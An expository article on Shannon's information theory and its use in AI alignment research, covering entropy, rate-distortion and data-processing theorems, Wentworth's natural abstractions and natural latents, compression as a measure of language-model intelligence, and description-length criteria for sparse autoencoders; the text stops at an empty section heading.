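# Shannon's information theory in AI alignment arguments about abstraction, compression and oversight

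## What Shannon's theory measures and proves

Information theory is the mathematics of how many symbols it takes to record a message and how fast a message can travel over an unreliable line. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, founded it in 1948 with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, where he described the basic problem as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. File compression, modems and mobile phones all use its results.

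Some writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, use Shannon's theory to argue that humans and AI systems will arrive at the same abstractions. Others use it to argue that the shortest description of a neural network is the best explanation of it, or that human feedback is a channel that can carry only a limited number of bits. Each argument relies on a definition or a theorem, and the theorems hold only under certain conditions.

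### Entropy and the cost of a record

Shannon's unit is the bit. A relay with two stable positions stores one bit, and N relays store N bits, because together they have 2^N possible states. If some outcomes are more common than others, a good code can do better than this by giving the common ones short labels. The entropy of a random variable X is the average number of bits it takes to record the outcome:

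H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

One of Shannon's examples is a source that emits the letter A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. The entropy formula gives 1.75 bits per letter. The code A = 0, B = 10, C = 110, D = 111 achieves exactly that average, compared with 2 bits per letter for a code that gives every letter the same number of digits.

The source-coding theorem extends this to sources in general. For long messages, some code can bring the average length arbitrarily close to H bits per symbol, and no code that allows exact recovery can average less. For example, 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 11% of the time have 2^1000 possible sequences. But the result will almost always have roughly 110 heads, and only about 2^500 sequences do. About 500 bits are enough to identify one of them, so the coin's entropy, written H(0.11), is about half a bit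 per flip.

Shannon also proved that, up to the choice of unit, this is the only formula that meets three reasonable requirements for a measure of uncertainty. He then remarked that the theory did not need this proof, since the real justification for the definition lay in its implications. That justification may not apply when someone uses entropy to describe a situation in which nobody is coding anything.

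KL divergence puts a price on having the wrong probabilities. If outcomes follow the distribution P and the designer of the code assumed Q, each outcome costs on average this many extra bits:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

Suppose the four letters above are actually equally common. Shannon's code then averages 2.25 bits per letter when 2 would be enough, so the divergence is 0.25 bits. Swapping the true and assumed probabilities can change the divergence. The divergence is infinite if the designer gave zero probability to something that happens.

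### Noise and capacity

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The mutual information between X and Y is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X before Y is known and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

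Shannon introduced his measure of the information sent over a noisy line with an example in which 1,000 random binary digits are sent each second and 1% arrive wrong. The line delivers 919 bits per second, because the receiver is left with 0.081 bits of uncertainty about each digit sent, and this is subtracted from the rate. Subtracting only the ten wrong digits would give 990, which is too high because the receiver doesn't know which ten are wrong. The same method would give 500 bits per second for a line of pure noise, since half its output matches the input by chance, though it conveys no information.

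Channel capacity is the largest number of bits per use that a noisy channel can carry with arbitrarily few errors. To calculate it, one takes the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input probabilities can produce:

C = max I(X;Y)

The noisy-channel theorem explains why C is called the capacity. At any rate below C, some code makes the frequency of errors as small as desired. Above C, no code can, and the receiver's remaining uncertainty about the message is at least the amount by which the rate exceeds C. The result for rates below C is surprising because a sender who fights noise by repeating everything must repeat more as the target for errors falls, which drives the rate towards zero. Shannon showed that better codes can make errors rare without this loss of rate. He averaged the error over a huge collection of random codes, found that the average was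 small, and concluded that at least one code in the collection must be good, without identifying which.

### Compression that tolerates errors

Often an approximate copy will do. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the fewest bits per symbol that keep the average error at or below a chosen level D. Shannon outlined the theory at the end of the 1948 paper and developed it in 1959, in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source with a Fidelity Criterion*. Writing X̂ for the copy, the definition is:

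R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all ways of making a copy with average error at most D

The copy can contain only the information about the original that the sender transmits. The mutual information between the original and the copy therefore measures how many bits the sender must transmit, and its minimum over all acceptable copies is the fewest bits that will produce one.

For fair coin flips, with error measured as the fraction of flips the copy gets wrong, a short argument yields the exact curve. Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, gives it as follows. Let Z mark the positions where the copy is wrong. Anyone who has both the copy and Z can restore the original, so the uncertainty that remains after seeing the copy is just uncertainty about Z. If at most a fraction D of the flips are wrong (and D is no more than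 one half), that uncertainty is at most H(D) bits per flip. The copy must therefore carry at least 1 − H(D) bits. A copy whose errors fall independently of its contents meets this floor, and so

R(D) = 1 − H(D)

H(0.11) is about 0.5, so allowing 11% errors reduces the bits needed to about 0.5 per flip, half of what perfect accuracy requires. The number falls fastest when few errors are allowed. It is 0.92 bits per flip at 1% errors, 0.19 at 25%, and zero at 50%, because the receiver can then toss their own coin.

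The obvious way to halve the number of bits is to send one flip from each pair and guess the other, which gets 25% of the flips wrong. Krishnamachari shows that no code working on pairs can do better at that rate. Only codes that treat very long runs of flips as single blocks can push the error down towards 11%.

### Limits on processing and guessing

The data-processing inequality is the theorem that no processing of a signal can add information about its source. If someone computes Z from Y, with no further access to X, then

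I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The proof takes two steps. Someone who already has Y learns nothing more about X from Z, so the pair (Y, Z) carries only I(X;Y) bits about X. Z alone cannot carry more than the pair, so I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y). A program that sharpens a blurred photograph adds no information about the scene, because the detail it adds comes from what photographs usually look like. Information about X therefore cannot increase along a chain of processing steps. This is the starting point for John Wentworth's work on natural latents, which are variables that capture what separate parts of a system have in common.

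The inequality does not mean that processing is useless. A ciphertext and its key together determine the message, so decryption adds nothing by Shannon's measure, though a reader who cannot carry it out is none the wiser for holding both. (Usable information, a later concept, counts only what an observer with limited computation can extract.)

Fano's inequality, which takes its name from the MIT information theorist Robert Fano, turns a shortage of bits into a rate of mistakes. Suppose X is one of M equally likely possibilities and someone guesses it after seeing Y. Then

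P(error) ≥ 1 − (I(X;Y) + 1) / log₂ M

Correcting a guess takes at most one bit to report whether it was wrong and, if it was, at most log₂ M more bits to identify the right answer among M possibilities. If wrong guesses were rare, the correction would take few bits on average, so little uncertainty could remain after seeing Y. But when Y provides few bits about the answer, much uncertainty remains, so wrong guesses cannot be rare.

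If a guesser has one bit of information about which of 1,024 possibilities is correct, the chance of error is at least 1 − (1 + 1)/10 = 0.8, since log₂ 1,024 = 10. With 8 bits, the bound falls to 10%.

The bound can be quite loose. A single yes-or-no answer leaves the guesser wrong about 99.8% of the time here, well above the 80% bound. The bound is lower because Fano's inequality applies to every signal that carries one bit on average, including one that names the right answer a tenth of the time and is otherwise blank. With that signal, the guesser is wrong only about 90% of the time. An argument can soundly use Fano's inequality to show that a task is impossible, provided it counts all the bits, but not to show that a task is possible.

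### One object and its shortest program

Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, so a single file on a disk has an entropy only relative to some distribution it is assumed to have come from.

The digits of π show the difference. If they are treated as random decimal digits, each requires log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so a million require about 3.3 million bits. But a machine that calculates π involves no chance. Shannon noted that such a source has zero entropy and needs no channel, because a second machine at the receiving end can calculate the same digits. He added that if this was impractical, the engineer could ignore how the digits were produced and treat them as random.

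Kolmogorov complexity, which the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1965, is the length of the shortest program that prints a given object and then stops. Unlike entropy, it does not require choosing a probability distribution. It is tiny for a million digits of π and about a million bits for a typical run of a million coin flips. Changing the programming language alters it by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for long objects but can outweigh everything else for short ones. If a source follows a distribution that a short program can compute, the expected Kolmogorov complexity of its output is close to the source's entropy. The complexity of any one output can still be far from that entropy, so a theorem about entropy does not automatically apply to the complexity of a particular object.

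No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Someone might always find a shorter program, and there is no general way to prove that none exists.

Minimum description length (MDL), which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is the workable relative. It is the principle of preferring the hypothesis that makes hypothesis plus data shortest to write down. In its simplest form, the two-part code, an analyst adds the bits that state the hypothesis H to the bits that record the data with its help:

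total length = L(H) + L(data | H)

Suppose 1,000 coin flips contain 110 heads. The hypothesis that the coin is fair takes almost no bits to state, but recording the flips under it takes 1,000 bits. Stating the share of heads takes about 10 bits and reduces the record of the flips to about 500, for a total of about 510, so MDL favors the biased coin. If there were 510 heads instead, stating the share would still take about 10 bits but would shorten the record by less than one bit, so MDL would favor the fair coin. MDL therefore discourages an analyst from fitting noise. It is computable because the analyst decides beforehand which hypotheses are allowed and how many bits each one takes to state, and different decisions can change which hypothesis it favors.

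### What the theorems take for granted

Shannon's definition of entropy starts from a set of possible events and their probabilities. "These probabilities are known but that is all we know," he wrote. This assumption is harmless for a coin but awkward for English. Shannon estimated that English is roughly 50% redundant, counting only structure that spans up to about eight letters, and including longer structure would raise the figure. The estimate therefore depends on the model of English as well as on the language itself. Anyone who speaks of the entropy of "the world" or "human values" should likewise specify a probability distribution.

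Rate-distortion theory also requires someone to choose a measure of error in advance. The 1948 paper lists several for continuous signals, such as the average squared difference, and mentions the measures implicit in the ear and brain. Shannon could give no explicit formula for these last measures, though he thought that enough experiments could in principle determine them. The rate-distortion curve depends on the chosen measure, and the theory cannot determine which errors matter.

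The theory's guarantees that good codes exist also depend on long blocks of data. Krishnamachari works out the best code with four codewords for blocks of three flips of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. It uses 0.667 bits per flip and gets 8.1% of flips wrong, while the limit for that error level is 0.475 bits. The excess shrinks roughly with the square root of the block length, so a tenfold reduction takes blocks a hundred times as long. The limits hold for blocks of any length, so an argument that borrows the theory can apply them to short messages, but a code that comes close to them may not exist at that length.

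The theorems also ignore how much computation a code requires. A random codebook that encodes blocks of 1,000 coin flips at half a bit per flip has 2^500 entries, more than any computer could store. Engineers didn't find practical codes that came close to the capacity of common noisy channels until the 1990s.

Shannon set meaning aside on the first page of his paper. Messages often refer to things, he wrote, but "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." The equipment has to work for every message someone might select, so only the messages' probabilities matter. A declaration of war and a string of gibberish need the same number of bits if they are equally likely. Philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Daniel Dennett inferred that a theory of what signals represent must come from outside Shannon's theory. Critics reply that Shannon was talking about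 the messages that go into the encoder. The signals that come out do have content, they argue, because each one stands for a message, so a theory of representation has to account for them.

Shannon soon became uneasy about how far his ideas had spread. According to *TMI*, a chapter of the Shannon biography *A Mind at Play*, the chairman of a professional group on information theory asked in 1955 whether its members should branch out into management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon answered in a 1956 editorial, "The Bandwagon". He wrote that the core of information theory was a strictly deductive branch of mathematics whose results were aimed in a very specific direction, and that a few exciting words such as "entropy" would not solve everyone's problems. He expected many of the concepts to prove useful in other fields, but said that establishing such uses was "not a trivial matter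 of translating words to a new domain" and would require forming hypotheses and testing them through slow, tedious experiments.

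## Abstraction as information that survives at a distance

The most developed use of Shannon's theory in AI alignment is a research programme that John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has pursued since about 2020. It starts from the fact that nobody tracks the world in full detail. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise obscures the hairs' effects before they reach the mouse.

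Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims, any of which could be false even if the others were true. The first is that, for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system contains all the information about it that is relevant to distant parts of the world. The second is that everyday human concepts such as trees, cars and temperature are summaries of this kind. The third is that a wide range of learning systems, including AI systems, will come to use the same summaries. If all three are true, researchers can hope to find the concept of a tree inside a neural network and recognize it. Human values might even be among the shared concepts, though the hypothesis doesn't require this.

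Chan, Lang and Jenner point out the further assumption that the shared summaries form a roughly discrete set. An observer could describe a gear by its rotation speed and temperature, or by any number of weighted mixtures of the two. The mixtures survive at a distance just as well, so something else has to explain why minds would settle on speed and temperature.

### The Telephone Theorem

In his best-known early result, from 2021, Wentworth treats the world as a game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. Layers of air between a hot toaster and a distant thermometer likewise pass on a "message" about the toaster's temperature.

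Suppose the message is two fair coin flips. Every player copies the first bit perfectly and flips the second with probability 0.1. After n players, the second bit is wrong with probability (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2, which approaches one half as n grows.

| Steps | Chance the noisy bit is wrong | Bits left about the noisy bit | Bits left about the copied bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 1 |
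| 5 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.008 | 1 |

Wentworth sketched a proof of a result that holds for any chain X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → … in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. For each step n, there is a function fₙ such that fₙ(Xₙ) keeps all the information Xₙ has about X₀, and the values of fₙ(Xₙ) converge to a limit as n grows. Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote the proof out in full.

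The proof starts from the data-processing inequality, which implies that I(X₀;Xₙ) never rises along the chain. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Far enough along, another step loses almost no information about X₀, so someone who sees Xₙ and someone who sees Xₙ₊₁ will hold almost the same beliefs about X₀. Those beliefs are the function fₙ. In the example, beliefs about the noisy bit approach fifty-fifty, while beliefs about the copied bit stay certain.

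Wentworth concluded that, in the long run, information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost, and that only quantities that stay the same from one layer to the next can preserve it. In a sealed box of gas, these include energy, volume and the number of molecules, the same ones physicists use to describe the gas.

The equality only has to hold in the limit, so many poor copies can redundantly preserve a quantity that no single copy preserves. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on, with an independent random error of typical size σ at every cut. Individual pieces tend to drift further from the original length, but the average length of the 2ⁿ pieces at step n changes less and less, and its typical error never exceeds σ.

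### Natural latents

The Telephone Theorem applies to a chain that someone must choose, and the summary depends on that choice. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) drop the chain in *Natural Latents* and ask when one agent's concepts will translate into another's.

Their two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probability of everything they might see there. Each explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, written Λ, which neither observes directly. A natural latent meets two conditions, up to a small error ε measured in bits:

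Mediation: I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε

Redundancy: H(Λ|X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X₂) ≤ ε

Mediation means that once someone knows Λ, looking at one part tells them nothing more about the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. An observer can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once they know it, the detailed state of one chunk doesn't help them predict the state of a distant one.

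The central theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant latent. Let Λ mediate between X₁ and X₂, and let Λ′ be something that an observer can read off from either part. Given Λ, the two parts are independent, so the reading from X₁ and the reading from X₂ must be independent too. But the readings are always equal. Two independent quantities can only always be equal if they are constant, so Λ must already fix the value of Λ′. With errors allowed, the result for two observables is:

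H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε(mediation) + 2ε(redundancy)

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The bias mediates exactly between the batches. The majority result in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average, mostly from coins that are close to fair. The theorem therefore implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately halves this bound, because one of them is zero. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

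Natural latents allow translation between agents. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent is assumed to be a mediator, so it determines Alice's even if it is not natural itself. A human concept that met the conditions would therefore be recoverable from an AI system's latents, even if they contained much extra detail, provided that they mediated between the same observables and the AI's predictions matched the human's.

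The converse also has a short proof. Suppose Alice's latent is a mediator and is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever mediator Bob uses. Bob could use X₁ itself, because once X₁ is known, X₂ gives no further information about it. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. These two requirements are the redundancy condition, so natural latents are the only mediators with this guarantee.

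Mediation alone would not be enough. In *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, Peeters (2026) studies the common factor model, a standard statistical tool that resembles a simple neural network. Even when an analyst knows the number of factors and has fixed their rotation, the data do not uniquely determine the factors.

The redundancy condition removes this freedom but is hard to satisfy. An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ share some quantity with certainty and are otherwise independent, so correlation alone is not enough. For the noisy bit before and after one step of Telephone, an empty latent leaves 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained, while a latent that copies the earlier bit misses redundancy by 0.47 bits.

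### The proof that failed and its replacement

Carol's coin also shows why the definition of redundancy matters. Two long batches of flips give nearly the same estimate of the bias, but neither is enough to determine its tenth decimal place, so H(Λ|X₁) is large when Λ is the exact bias. Wentworth and Lorell originally used a looser condition, under which the second batch adds little information about Λ once the first is known. They call latents that meet this condition stochastic, and they introduced the stricter, deterministic kind in July 2024 in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*.

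Deterministic latents give cleaner theorems, but stochastic ones cover more cases. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error. This is easy to prove when the errors are exactly zero. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof of the approximate case, and in August they announced their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, with errors growing by a factor of at most 9.

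Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood tried to improve that factor, but after about 20 hours of work they found a fatal flaw in the proof. One step replaced the latent with a fresh random draw based on X₁ alone. This supposedly added only a small error, but with Lorell's help they built cases in which the added error had no limit. Lorell soon showed that the step works for a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, but this did not settle the original conjecture. In January, Gillen and Harwood (2026) reported in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they could not prove it either. In numerical searches over small cases, they never found a deterministic error more than about 1.82 times the stochastic one. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem in a year or two.

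Lorell published a proof seven months later, in August 2026, after about a month of working with frontier language models. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that for any two finite observables there is a deterministic latent whose three errors add up to at most C times the total for any stochastic latent, with C = 1771. Another researcher had independently written out the conjecture in Lean, and the proof carried over to that version, which makes it unlikely that the AI had proved the wrong statement. Further AI-assisted work reduced C to 698 and then to 96, and extended the result to more than two observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are. For two observables, the smallest possible value of C is between 1.948 and 96.

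A factor of 96 is still large. For two single-bit observables, at least one of two latents, an empty one or a copy of one bit, always has a total error of half a bit or less. The theorem improves on that only if the stochastic error is below about 0.005 bits. Lorell expects the factor to fall much further and wants a proof that people can follow, since the present one gives little idea of why the result is true.

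None of this affected the theorems in Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 paper, which use the deterministic condition throughout and whose proofs never relied on the failed step. But because of the failure, nobody could be sure until August 2026 that considering only deterministic latents left out nothing important.

### Objections and replies

Chan, Lang and Jenner's most serious objection is that two variables can have high mutual information even when computing one from the other is infeasible. A one-way permutation, for example, scrambles a string in a way that is easy to carry out but practically impossible to undo. The original and scrambled strings still have the greatest possible mutual information, because each determines the other. Wentworth agreed entirely and said this was his main problem at the time. The 2025 theorems do not solve it. If Λ is a natural latent, a scrambled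 copy of Λ meets the same conditions equally well, and the two count as translations of each other under the theorem, so Wentworth and Lorell promise translation only "in principle". A theorem about usable information would come closer to what interpretability researchers need.

The choice of variables is harder to settle. Suppose two particles are either both to the left of some point or both to the right. Either particle's position shows which side they are on, so that fact is redundant. If the same particles are instead described by their center of mass and the distance between them, only the center of mass shows the side, and the fact is no longer redundant. Physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth replied that physics determines the right variables. Because interactions are local, he argued, it makes sense to describe the world patch by patch, and changing how one describes a single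 patch does not change the result. One of the critics was not convinced, since a center of mass is a reasonable way to describe many particles and it combines the positions of distant ones. The 2025 paper does not resolve the dispute, because it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂.

The theory has clearly become less dependent on infinite limits. The Telephone Theorem describes what remains after infinitely many steps, but people use concepts at ordinary distances. A gear's speed, for example, matters to someone standing beside it but not to someone in another galaxy. In the chain above, 0.56 bits of information about the noisy bit would remain after 100 steps if each player flipped it with probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, although the limit is still zero. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the same criticism of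 a related theorem of Wentworth's about redundant information. Soares found that the theorem required infinitely many variables, so it could not be applied to windows, of which there are finitely many. He also constructed a case where the information in the infinite system differed from the limit of the finite ones. Wentworth accepted the general criticism and later said that the finite case had proved harder than he expected. The natural latent theorems answer the criticism because they need only two observables and give their errors in bits.

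These results do not show that abstractions are small. Wentworth once described the existence of low-dimensional summaries as "basically proven", but when Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that no theorem addressed dimension, he conceded that he had been overexcited. The gap remains, because a natural latent can be as large as the data. If X₁ and X₂ are identical copies of a million random bits, their natural latent is the whole million bits. Soares made a similar complaint about another of Wentworth's results, which assumes that a small summary of the data exists and derives a simple form for the probability distribution. Soares thought the existence of such summaries was what needed explaining, and Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap.

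Wentworth and Lorell also found a weakness in their own theorems, which tolerate errors in mediation and redundancy but require the agents' predictions to match exactly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) describes a channel that takes in a million random bits. Alice is almost sure that the channel copies them, and Bob is almost sure that its output is unrelated noise, but each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. Yet Alice's natural latent contains all million bits and Bob's is empty, each with an error of around a billionth of a bit.

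One can reply that Alice and Bob believe in different worlds, and that 50 bits of evidence would persuade either of them that the other is right. Wentworth and Lorell also found a partial repair, in which each agent builds a latent by resampling the observables. The two agents then agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent implies about the channel. They proved a general bound of this kind, but it worsens as the number of variables grows. This matters for AI because a system more capable than people would presumably predict some things better than they do, and the exact theorem would not apply to those things.

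### Whether networks learn the same representations

No theorem yet shows that learning systems will adopt natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell give intuitive reasons to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, which suits a system with limited bandwidth. It is also the largest redundant variable, which suits a system that cannot rely on any single input. Harwood doubts that the environment determines a system's concepts to this extent. He argues that a system with a black-and-white camera would not form the concept of blue, and he attributes convergence, where it occurs, to similar senses, goals and constraints. Wentworth holds that a system could manage without the natural abstractions, but only by using enormously more computation or data.

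Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly empirical, but in 2023 Chan, Lang and Jenner could find no major experiments from his programme. The evidence they collected from elsewhere was mixed. Image-recognition networks often develop similar circuits. But copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their training runs generalized differently, and small networks trained on a mathematical task learned different representations even with the same architecture and data order.

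By 2025 Wentworth and Lorell were more confident. They pointed to the success of merging separately trained networks and to work by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, whose "Platonic representation hypothesis" (2024) is that different networks are converging on a common representation of reality. Similar representations would support the claim that minds converge, but they wouldn't show that the shared representation is a natural latent. Showing that would require choosing observables and measuring the mediation and redundancy errors.

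Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof, first published in 2025, that convergence is perfect in deep linear networks, a simplified kind of network without the nonlinear steps that give ordinary networks most of their power. Two of these networks can differ in width and depth and train on different data, and still every pair of layers ends up with the same representation, up to a rotation. Most solutions that fit the data equally well lack this property. The networks reach one that has it because of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts a network in small steps using random samples of data. The agreement in this model therefore depends on how the networks learn as well as on what they learn about, and the proof does not extend to a brain or to an AI system trained in some other way. Ziyin and Chuang also identify at least six ways the convergence can break down.

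## Compression as a test of intelligence and of explanation

Even if AI systems share people's abstractions, researchers need ways to judge how much a system has learned and whether they have understood it correctly. Some use compression to test both. For language models, the link between prediction and compression is exact.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its log loss on a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a token with probability 1/8 has a log loss of 3 bits. If a sender and a receiver both have the model, the sender can use arithmetic coding to transmit a text in almost exactly as many bits as the model's total log loss on that text.

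Arithmetic coding starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The sender divides it into one piece per possible token, each as wide as the model's probability for that token, keeps the piece for the actual token, and divides that piece in the same way for the next one. After tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4, the remaining piece has width 1/64. A binary fraction that identifies this piece takes 6 bits, plus at most 2 extra bits for the whole text. Apart from these extra bits, the average code length is the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, and training can reduce only the divergence.

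### From shorter codes to higher scores

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works in practice. They used Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model trained mainly on text, to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, images and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model |
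|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used by 7zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Small language model (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008 |

Chinchilla even beat PNG on images (58.5%) and FLAC on speech (30.3%), although those formats are designed for such data. (The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla still lower figures, 43.4% and 16.4%.)

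The last column counts the model as part of the compressed file. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the "compressed" gigabyte is 140 times larger than the original. Compared with LZMA2, the model saves about 0.15 gigabytes per gigabyte of text, so it would have to compress roughly 950 gigabytes before the savings matched its own size. Counting the model is necessary for finding the shortest description of one file, as MDL requires, but not for measuring how well the model predicts new text. In a third way of counting, prequential coding, the receiver gets only the training program, and both sides train the same model on the data as it arrives.

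Delétang and colleagues also turned compressors into predictors, by giving a high probability to any continuation that adds little to the compressed length. Images generated with gzip this way were much noisier than Chinchilla's. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, have since proved when conversion works in each direction. Any efficient predictor yields an efficient compressor that is at most 2 bits worse on average. An efficient compressor yields an efficient predictor, with no loss, if it preserves alphabetical order. Such a compressor gives neighboring codes to all texts with the same beginning, so a quick search can measure what share of the possible codes they occupy, which gives the probability of that beginning.

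Good prediction always gives good compression, but without this ordering, good compression can coexist with very poor prediction, provided that one-way functions exist, as cryptographers widely believe. Suppose a source prints 2,000 pseudorandom bits followed by the 1,000-bit seed that generated them. A compressor can send just the seed. A predictor that reads from left to right can't guess the pseudorandom bits in any reasonable time, so an encoding based on its predictions needs about 2,000 bits before it reaches the seed.

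The claim that better compression means more intelligence goes further than any of these theorems. It predates today's language models. The Hutter Prize, launched in 2006, rewards whoever compresses a file of Wikipedia text the most. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They measured how many bits per character 31 public models needed to compress recent web text, code and mathematics papers, and compared this with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks. The correlation was about −0.95 in each area, so scores rose almost linearly as the number of bits fell.

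This is a correlation among models that had much in common, though Huang and colleagues call it a universal principle. More data and more computation improve both compression and test scores, so either could produce the correlation. The study also left out poorly trained models, and it excluded models fine-tuned to answer questions because they no longer predict arbitrary text. A chatbot can therefore be more useful than its base model but compress worse. Log loss counts every bit equally, so a wrong final digit in a long worked solution may add only a few bits to the code, even though the solution would get no marks on a test.

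*Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) extends the measure to systems that use tools and search. The extended measure counts the hints and corrections a system needs before it produces something an observer will accept. Someone has to choose the observer's standard, which has the same role as the measure of error in rate-distortion theory.

### Short descriptions of activations

Compression is also used in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. A network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, are hard to read because single units usually respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature will mean one thing. Researchers usually judge the result by its accuracy and its sparsity, the number of features active at once.

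Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose description length instead of sparsity. They imagine a sender who wants to give a friend the activations to within some tolerance. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for each input, a list of the active features and their strengths. With enough data the cost of the dictionary becomes negligible, and the cost per input is at most about

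DL = L₀ (B + log₂ D)

where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits used for each strength, and log₂ D is the number of bits needed to pick one feature from a dictionary of D.

For one set of autoencoders trained on the language model GPT-2, L₀ is 65, D is 25,000 and B is 7, which gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, but this comparison overstates the autoencoders' advantage, because they reproduce only 93% of the variance.

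Sparsity alone would favor a much larger dictionary. With a separate entry for every possible activation, one feature would always be enough, but the dictionary would just be a lookup table. For sequences of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, naming the entry takes about 2,000 bits, so the formula gives roughly 2,006. (Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them.) Either figure is higher than the real autoencoder's, and the formula understates the lookup table's description length because it leaves out the dictionary itself, which is far too large to ignore. For the real autoencoder, doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active feature, so it is worthwhile only if it eliminates at least three of the 65.

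The same reasoning applies to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with many narrow ones. Suppose two independent features are each active 10% of the time. Adding a third feature for when both are active lowers the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19, which is better by the sparsity measure. But it raises the description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits, which is worse by MDL. If the two features always occurred together, replacing them with a single combined feature would halve the description length, so the change would be better by both measures.

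Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained autoencoders of different widths, kept those with the same reconstruction error (0.015), and rounded the strengths to about 5 bits. The narrow autoencoders learned dots and small fragments, and the widest learned features that looked like whole digits from the training set. The autoencoder with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is encouraging, but the researchers judged the features by eye, and people already know what the sensible parts of a handwritten digit are.

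A short description can be unreadable, as a zip file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call independent additivity, which says that the explanation of several features together must be the sum of their separate explanations. Otherwise a reader would have to consider how features interact, and 25,000 features form more than 300 million pairs. Autoencoders that simply add up their features meet the requirement automatically. The method therefore selects the shortest description among those that people have some hope of reading, a restriction that does not come from MDL.

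*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) addresses part of this problem by counting two lengths, one for describing the parts of a model and one for stating what they mean. But the length of any description depends on the language it is written in. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that, under MDL with a fixed language, at most 2ᵏ predictors can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, so a short rule that fits a lot of data is unlikely to fit by luck. This is a good reason to trust the rule on similar data, but it has no bearing on whether people will understand the rule.

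### Short descriptions of parameters

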